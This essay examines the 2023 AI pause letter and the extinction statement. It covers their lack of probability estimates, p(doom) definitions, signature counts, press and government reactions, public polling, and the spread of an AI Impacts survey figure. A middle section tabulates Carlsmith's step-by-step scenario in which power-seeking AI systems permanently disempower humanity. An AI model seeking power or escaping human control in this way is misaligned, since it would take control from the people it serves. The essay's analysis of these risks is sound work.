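# Do AI Risk Warnings Need Numbers? The 2023 Extinction Statement and the Pause Letter

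## What did the two statements say, and what did they leave out?

Two public warnings about artificial intelligence appeared in the spring of 2023, ten weeks apart. In the pause letter, researchers, executives and public figures asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In the extinction statement, which is a single sentence, the signers placed human extinction from AI among the dangers the whole world should work to reduce. Both documents drew many signatures and heavy press coverage, but neither contains an estimate of how likely the harm is. People who worry about AI have argued ever since over whether such warnings should include a probability.

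### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from powerful technologies. Its staff wrote the text. They consulted Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers first saw the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it.

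The pause letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, and to keep the halt going "for at least 6 months". The pause should be verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on sale.

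So the letter does contain figures, but only for the remedy it proposes. The Future of Life Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, it suggested only that the computing power used in a training run could serve as a proxy, and it left the threshold open. The letter's key phrase on the danger is that advanced AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", which presents harm as possible but gives no probability. The letter also gives no date by which the harm might happen. The closest the Institute came was in the FAQs, where it assumed that AI able to match people at almost any task would arrive "sooner than many expected", but allowed that it might be wrong.

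### The extinction statement

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signers declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they place that task beside the work on other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as their examples.

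David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He also told the committee that for most of his career the subject had been taboo, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. The Center's short preamble fits that account. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge is more than a belief that many people happen to share: each of them also knows that the others hold it. A list of names can produce that without any figure for the danger. (Krueger himself was readier to give a date than a probability. In the same opening remarks he put superintelligent AI about five years away if nobody acts, and offered no odds of extinction.)

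On the day the extinction statement was released, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, listed what it left out: which risks the signers had in mind, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do it. The second item seems slightly off, since extinction is about as severe as a harm can be. Readers cannot tell from the sentence how likely extinction is or when it might come.

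The extinction statement also dropped the earlier letter's request for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had faulted that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He signed the new statement, which has even less nuance but doesn't ask anyone to stop anything. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Courthouse News that it had kept the statement to one sentence so that people who disagreed about risks and solutions could all sign.

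### Words in place of odds

The extinction statement comes closest to a measurement when it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most readers have some sense of how seriously governments treat those two dangers and can apply it to AI. But the statement compares priorities, and a priority depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how far effort could reduce the risk. The word "extinction" specifies only how bad the harm would be. Someone could therefore sign the statement whether they thought AI catastrophe was about as probable as nuclear war, or much less probable but more final or more neglected.

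Publicity for the statement blurred this distinction at once. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) wrote in The New York Times that the signers wanted society to treat AI as a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Both phrases shift the emphasis from the importance of the work to the size of the danger. Anyone who read only the headline could infer a rough magnitude that no signer had endorsed.

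The choice of examples also mattered, because some readers used them to gauge how serious the AI risk was. Under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on such risks, one commenter was surprised that climate change was missing. The commenter argued that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling fairly well, so giving AI the same attention as pandemics was not very reassuring. Others thought the omission was wise because naming climate change might have angered both the American left and right. One commenter doubted that many people would put AI on a par with climate change, and another found it strange to treat nuclear war and pandemics as the lesser risks.

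"A global priority" is vaguer. The phrase places the task high on a list without specifying its rank, and the word "a" allows for any number of other priorities. The signatories did not commit to a budget or to giving anything up.

In the pause letter, the Institute instead asked four questions. It asked whether people should let machines flood the channels of information with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should build nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. These questions are about choices, so a reader is less likely to respond by asking "how likely is that?", as they might to a forecast. The Institute then says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and a reader can agree whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 60%.

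The pause letter also demands that AI systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The phrase is a verbal probability, meaning that it expresses likelihood in words instead of a number, and the letter's footnote to it gives no percentage. The demand shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system is safe without the people raising the alarm having to show that it is dangerous or how dangerous it is.

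The Future of Life Institute added that confidence in a system's safety must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". One simple way to formalize this is to cap the expected loss. If a society will accept an expected loss of at most *c*, and an accident would cause a loss of *L*, then the highest probability of an accident it should tolerate is *c*/*L*. A tenfold increase in *L* therefore reduces the tolerable probability to a tenth. The Institute stated the direction of this relationship but gave no values for the acceptable expected loss, the possible loss or the tolerable probability.

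### Quantified warnings and p(doom)

Both texts are unquantified statements, meaning that they warn of a harm without giving its probability. A quantified warning gives a probability or a range for the harm, such as "a 10% chance of extinction". Two figures associated with the texts do not do this. The six months in the pause letter is the length of the proposed pause, and the 61% in the Center's press release is the share of Americans in a poll who said they believed AI threatened humanity's future.

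Such a figure is usually called p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to the paper, "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for calculating the number. Estimates differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

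Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), listed several things the term can mean. It can be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200. It can also be the chance of death if someone builds human-level AI, or if someone builds superintelligence, which is a further step. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it destroys humanity. That person can honestly report either 25% or 10% (0.4 × 0.25). A commenter on King's essay gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both expect humanity to lose control of its future but think AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Alice answers 90% because she counts the loss of control as doom, while Bob answers 5% because he counts only the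 killing.

An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe means little unless readers know what question was asked and who answered it. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human power. The question defined the outcome carefully but set no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. That study put an adapted version of the question to people about to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap to a self-selected audience, changes to the wording and answer format, and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

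### What counts as spread

The "spread" of a warning also needs to be divided into five measures: signatures, press coverage, repetition by officials, public concern and action taken. Signatures show who will publicly endorse a text. Coverage shows what editors think worth printing, which may depend more on the signers' fame than on the wording. Officials may repeat a warning without acting on it, and public concern, which pollsters measure, may rise for reasons unrelated to a particular document.

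The two statements are hard to compare on action because only the pause letter has an obvious test, which is whether the labs stopped training larger models for six months. The extinction statement called for treating the risk as a priority, and almost any later AI policy, or a good deal of talk, could count as doing that.

### Three claims about numbers

People who argue about probabilities in AI warnings tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

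One claim is that numbers are necessary. A reader of King's essay came close to making it, objecting that people who are told AI is "risky" will answer that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. The reader could see no way out of that exchange without probabilities and expected values. One warning that spread widely without a figure is enough to refute the general claim, provided its readers didn't get a figure from the surrounding coverage, such as experts' estimates that newspapers printed next to the statement. A warning could also gather signatures without a probability and still need one before a government would spend money on it, so the claim has to be tested separately for each measure of uptake.

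A weaker claim is that numbers help. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommended ranges over phrases like "very unlikely", because people mean different things by those words and common units prevent misunderstandings. It would take further evidence to show that a warning people understand better also reaches more people. The best test is a split-sample experiment, in which researchers randomly give some respondents a warning with a probability and others the same warning without it, so that any difference in their answers comes from the wording. Researchers would also need to vary the probability, since 1% may reassure someone whom 30% would frighten. Comparing real warnings provides weaker evidence, because they also differ in who signed them and what else was in the news that week.

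King argued the opposite, that numbers do harm. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, King wrote, and they also find the idea of AI killing everyone odd, so combining the two makes both easier to dismiss. King added that campaigners had persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while keeping most of their probability estimates within academic settings. King called all this "complete speculation", based partly on arguments on Twitter. The post on LessWrong quotes a different objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades. He objects that people who give the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen, and that the number becomes part of their identity, like an astrological sign.

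To show that a figure does harm, a researcher would have to compare the same warning with and without it and find that the figure lowers trust, reduces concern or makes fewer people willing to sign, for example. Finding no benefit would not be enough, and neither would finding mockery, since people also share things they mock. The second and third claims can both be true, because a newspaper editor may want a percentage for the headline even if a cautious scientist would refuse to sign a statement that included it.

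## How far did the two statements spread, and among whom?

Within weeks, both statements reached newspapers around the world and the offices of several heads of government. Ordinary Americans' worry about AI hardly changed that spring, and no AI company stopped training larger models.

### Signatures

Reported signature counts for the pause letter varied by source and date. The Future of Life Institute privately approached hundreds of researchers and executives before releasing the letter, about a week after the date on it. Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* gave the first widely reported total, more than 1,100, on 29 March. By 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the figure at more than 1,800. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, published the same week, gave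 a figure of more than 30,000.

These figures are probably compatible. The Institute kept collecting signatures that week but stopped displaying new ones while its staff checked them. A reporter who counted the visible names would have got a far lower number than one who knew how many people had filled in the form.

The Future of Life Institute gave the pause letter's total as "more than 30,000" signatures in both September 2023 and March 2024. The counter on the letter's page showed 31,810 in 2026. An older copy of the Institute's *FLI Open Letters* shows the same number, so the counter has probably stopped, although the letter's page still invites people to sign. Totals close to 34,000 also circulate. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two MIT students wrote for a course, gives the highest figure, over 50,000 in less than two months. It doesn't explain where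 that figure came from, and the Institute's later statements don't support it.

Even the lower figure is a poor measure of reach. The Institute's earlier open letter against autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures, so by that count it would be a bigger event than the pause letter.

Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters began signing other people's names, so the Institute had to check the signatures. The list came to include Xi Jinping, Yann LeCun and Sam Altman, whose own company, OpenAI, was among those the letter asked to stop work. When Gorrell asked about Altman and Bill Gates for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre, then the Institute's vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened the vetting. Altman's name came back after the official release, and the rapper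 Ja Rule appeared near the top. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they didn't trust any of it.

By 31 March the Future of Life Institute was vouching for the names at the top of the pause letter's list of signatories. It now checks every published signature on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names, according to its notice. It labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced publicly that they signed. Readers can therefore be much more confident in the famous names than in the total.

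The Center for AI Safety avoided most of this trouble by starting with a small group. Roose reported that its staff first showed the extinction statement to a few prominent researchers, and that it then reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The Center confirmed signers by email or through personal contact. Its web page sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with no obvious category for ordinary members of the public. Because the 350 signers form a selected list and the pause letter was closer to a petition, it makes no sense to call one text a hundred times more popular than the other.

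The pause letter's signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Yoshua Bengio and some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Vice found nobody from OpenAI among them. The extinction statement was signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Its signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. Meta's leaders did not sign it. The Center for AI Safety also accepted signatures from some people with expertise in other fields, including the singer Grimes and a former president of Estonia.

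Struckman and Kupiec thought that expert signatures gave the pause letter the credibility that made it famous, and that the press then ignored nearly all of those experts in favour of Musk and a few others. That seems right, and it makes the two texts hard to use as evidence about wording, because three chief executives warning that their own products might lead to human extinction would have made news with or without a percentage.

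### Press coverage

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of articles about either statement, and the available records are mostly the organisers' own lists. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a year-end newsletter, lists a front-page story in The New York Times and reports by the BBC, Reuters, The Guardian, CNN, the Financial Times and others. The Future of Life Institute called coverage of its letter "intense". Both organisations had reason to emphasise their press coverage, but the front-page story is easy to check.

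Much of the pause letter's coverage was hostile. Reuters reported that four AI experts cited in the letter had expressed concern about it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the first paper in its footnotes, said the Institute had misused her research, which dealt with existing language models and the concentration of power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to help the companies it was supposed to restrain. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education and health care. None of the critics quoted by Vice and Fortune complained that the letter gave no probability. They objected to the harms it emphasized or the pause it proposed, and a figure for the risk of extinction would not have addressed either objection.

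Broader studies of AI news suggest that extinction was not the main story. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks featured in 6.7% of the North American coverage and 9.0% of the European coverage in its sample, while societal risks featured in 50.9% of the North American coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about AI in Sweden increased sharply from January 2023. Most of the growth in articles about risk concerned short-term harms. Articles about long-term harms rose more modestly, and most articles made no argument about risk.

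The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a rival explanation for whatever increase did occur. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news stories from before and after the release, looking for "frames", or words that evoke particular situations, such as being at risk. Articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share with a "warning" frame grew to as much as three times its earlier level. References to "AI dangers" with no further explanation also became more common. Because the comparison divides coverage at a product launch four months before the pause letter, it cannot separate the effect of the two statements from the effect of millions of people trying a chatbot. Editors were probably already looking for warnings about AI when the statements came out.

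### Heads of government

The White House's first public reaction came at a press briefing in late March 2023. The Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted a warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent. The warning came from Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than the pause letter, which he thought understated the danger, as reported in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

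Two months later a reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement, and she answered soberly that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The Center for AI Safety presented the contrast as a rapid change of attitude. It also pointed to the administration's new research plan, which called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). But the administration's attitude had begun to change before the Center published the statement. The White House had released the research plan a week earlier, on 23 May. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 May, and President Biden dropped in, according to Kane (2023), in *Pool Reports*.

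Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to a UK government notice. All three had signed the extinction statement by the time it was released six days later. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he accepted there were concerns about an existential risk but also stressed the benefits. The day after the statement came out, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch".

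The extinction statement's most prominent repetition came on 13 September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in full in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and did not put any odds on extinction (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, so she evidently did not read the statement as a reason to slow down.

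Sunak quoted the sentence in full on 26 October, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). But he introduced the loss of human control over AI as a risk "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", which expresses a low probability in words. Many of the signers might have rejected that estimate, but they had given none of their own for him to contradict, so a politician quoting them could supply whatever likelihood suited the speech.

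The extinction statement was easy to quote because it was short and contained no specific request, so leaders could read it aloud without taking a position on any law. The pause letter was harder to use this way because endorsing it meant endorsing a halt. Still, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used the letter to press member states to act faster on the agency's existing AI ethics principles.

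### The public

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled American adults online about the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June, three days after its release. It recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in studies, and analysed answers from 2,407 adults. It then adjusted the results to match the US population by age, sex, race, income, education, party and state.

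Researchers estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed. Support was lowest among adults under 25, but a majority of every age group was in favour. These figures don't measure how far the statement had spread, because the researchers showed it to everyone before asking about it, so people could agree without having heard of it before.

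Worry is a better test, and it barely changed. In the June poll, about 68% of adults worried about AI's effects on their daily lives "only a little bit" or less. Compared with a similar poll in mid-April, the share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities estimated a 52% chance that a random June respondent was more worried than a random April respondent, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The uncertainty around that estimate included negligible change. The April poll also came after the pause letter, so the comparison cannot show the letter's effect, and the June poll came only three days after the extinction statement, which left little time for it to change opinions.

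The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean, so it is a poor guide to what most Americans think.

The question's format may have affected the answers as much as people's opinions did. In the April poll, when Rethink Priorities offered a scale of words, 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI. Two months later, the median estimate was 15%. Those results are hard to reconcile unless many people treat a percentage question differently, or the two questions differed in other ways. Rethink Priorities warned that answers could be very sensitive to the wording and answer options, and that respondents may not understand what different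 probabilities imply.

People could agree with the statement without thinking the risk was high. If 59% agreed and half the public put the risk at about 15% or less, then at least 9% of adults did both (59 + 50 − 100). The true share is probably much larger.

Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, which one respondent thought "a little extreme". The lack of a probability was not among the common complaints, but this is weak evidence that nobody missed one, since people rarely object to the absence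 of information they haven't thought of. Those who called extinction far-fetched were in effect estimating its probability themselves. A figure might have persuaded some of them that the danger was more serious than they assumed, or given them a specific number to reject.

The longest series of surveys on awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival. It asks Americans to name, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. The question does not mention AI, so it comes closer than the Rethink Priorities poll to measuring what people already had in mind. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey. The Observatory ran that survey more than five years after its founding in 2021,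 so probably in 2026.

The overall rise is large, but its timing does not fit the statements especially well. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of sampling error is roughly three to five percentage points either way. The rise from 7% to 12% is slightly more than chance would easily produce, and it came during the months when ChatGPT became popular, GPT-4 was released and the pause letter appeared. The extinction statement and the speeches that quoted it came in the next interval, which had a rise of three points. That rise is the smallest in the series and could be noise. The largest rise came after April 2024, when neither document was still news.

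The Observatory also recruits through Prolific, and its author called the measure rough because some participants do not take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. One commenter pointed out that people may know the case for AI risk and still rank three other dangers above it. The author replied that asking for probabilities had worked less well because many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they did not see AI as an existential risk. This is also a reason to be cautious about the Rethink Priorities mean of 26%.

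Polling from 2026 suggests that more voters expect AI to cause human extinction than consider it a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. These ratios are imprecise because the percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction apparently made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

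Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and a colleague think this is because the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. If that explanation is right, a better estimate of the odds would not raise their concern much, because these voters already accept that the odds are high. Most of them still don't give the risk the priority that the extinction statement asked for.

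### Action

The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for. A year after its release, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers and heard from 37, almost none of whom had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They had signed mostly to draw attention to the speed of development.

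Governments did more than the companies. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and no new laws. By March 2024 Aguirre could add President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries agreed to cooperate on AI safety at a summit in Britain. The European Parliament had also passed the AI Act.

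All of these came after the pause letter, but some came before the extinction statement. The White House had met AI executives on 4 May, and Sam Altman had already testified to the Senate when Roose reported the statement's release. Even when an action followed one of the texts, it is hard to show that the text caused it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before either document. DW reported that the Center for AI Safety timed its release for a meeting of US and EU officials in Sweden, so official attention was partly a reason for the statement as well as a result of it. The Center has a better claim to have influenced the British summit, where it served as a technical adviser on the science track, but that influence would have come through its staff's advice rather than the statement itself.

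The Center wrote at the end of 2023 that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in America and Britain. Its evidence was that those leaders had responded to it or answered questions about it. Von der Leyen's speech is stronger evidence, since she used the sentence to introduce her proposal for the international panel. But she may already have wanted the panel and found the quotation useful.

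The letter may have affected the companies even though no pause followed. Peter Reiner, a University of British Columbia professor who signed it, believed it had given them some justification for being cautious and that they had slowed down a little. He admitted that it was impossible to know whether they would have gone faster without it.

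## Was the debate around the statements free of numbers?

Neither statement contains a probability of catastrophe, but people following AI news in the spring of 2023 could easily have come across one. A footnote in the pause letter cites a report that puts the danger at more than 10%. Five days before the first news stories about the letter, The New York Times printed an essay claiming that half the experts in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similar.

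### The estimate behind the footnote

The Future of Life Institute supports the phrase "profound risks" with a footnote listing twelve books and papers. One of them, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has a probability in its abstract. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

He estimated the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and those systems permanently take control from humanity. He divided this scenario into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. He could then multiply the probabilities, because the chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B if A has happened.

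| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
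| The problem grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a point or two for scenarios that do not fit every step. The total is sensitive to each guess. Raising only the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, would bring it to about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admitted his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

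He also worried that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so that adding steps lowers the total. To check, he wrote a three-step version, which also gave roughly 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is a weak check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions.

In May 2022, ten months before the pause letter, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't change the six original figures, so readers can't tell which step he had reconsidered. He had given numbers because he thought they conveyed his guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made productive disagreement easier. The Institute cited his report as evidence of the risk but left out his estimate. Both estimates were in the report's abstract, but few newspaper readers would have followed the footnote to it.

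The 61% in the Center for AI Safety's press release came from an opinion poll, so the Center did not point its readers to any estimate of the risk.

### What AI Impacts asked researchers

The figure that journalists and campaigners repeated most that spring came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, and Katja Grace leads its surveys. In the summer of 2022, it emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial.

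In one broad question, respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero. Overall, they were more hopeful than worried, with a median of 10% and a mean of 24% for the best outcome.

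AI Impacts asked random subsets of the respondents two narrower questions. The first was how likely progress in AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The second specified a cause for the same outcome, human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

One person could not sensibly give those two answers, because losing control of AI is only one way it could lead to extinction. But different people answered each question, so AI Impacts suggested the gap might be noise. It also suggested that a specific story may seem more likely than a general one, a well-known error in judging probabilities.

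### How it became "half of AI researchers"

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in The New York Times on 24 March 2023, asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half the engineers who built it had told them there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote it with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harms from social media and AI. They wrote that a 2022 survey had asked more than 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about AI risk, and that "half of those surveyed" had given a 10% or greater chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

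The essay combined figures from different groups. More than 700 people answered some part of the survey, but only 162 answered the loss-of-control question, and 81 of those gave 10% or more. AI Impacts had also recruited people because they had published at a conference, whether or not they had any connection to a leading company.

The claim became simpler as it spread. Mathias Sundin collected later versions in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News. The version on Harris's website changed half of "those surveyed" to half of AI researchers and dropped the possibility of disempowerment, leaving only extinction. Max Tegmark, whose Institute had organised the pause letter, made the same two changes in Time. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, also dropped the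 10%. It sounds more alarming than the survey but gives almost no information about the odds, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand also believes that AI could cause extinction.

The airplane comparison helped spread the survey figure. A columnist for Stuff (2023) in South Africa repeated both in April. Harris and Raskin used the figure three times in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that Harris shared as a video on 13 April. By 26 May, four days before the extinction statement, AI Impacts had listed nine articles and interviews from 2023 that cited its survey. Five were in The New York Times, and the others were in Bloomberg, Vox, The Economist and Politico.

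Harari signed the pause letter and Tegmark promoted it. The letter gave no odds, but both published the odds elsewhere under their own names. BroBible quoted the letter and Harris's version of the figure in the same article.

### Was the figure wrong?

Sundin called the claim a "factoid" and argued that the loss-of-control question had a response rate of only 4%, since 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted had answered it. This objection is mistaken because most respondents never saw the question. AI Impacts had randomly assigned it to a fraction of them to keep the survey short. Grace reported in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that in the next survey, which had nearly the same design, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

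A small random subset makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points either way. That is too wide for fine distinctions, but an error of that size would not make a small minority look like half.

The survey's low overall response rate is a better objection. About 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have said. "Half of the researchers who answered" would have been accurate, but writing "half of AI researchers" means assuming that the others felt the same way, including those who had never published at either conference.

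Sundin also accused Harris and Tegmark of picking the question with the scarier answer, a median of 10% rather than 5%. But by his own count 559 people answered the broad question, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Campaigners could have used that question and still said "nearly half", although "extremely bad" might cover disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace guessed that much of that category did refer to disasters on the scale of extinction, because the narrower questions had given similar medians. Opponents could have used the same answers to write that a quarter of AI researchers saw no risk.

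Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, went further in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, calling the claim false and asking The New York Times and Time to correct it. She also objected to the funding of AI Impacts, whose backers included Open Philanthropy and other organisations already concerned about existential risk from AI. Grace replied in the FAQ that money for such surveys was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on paying respondents to attract people who might not otherwise take part.

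Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported different objections from researchers to the larger survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared AI, and he doubted that respondents were doing any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics.

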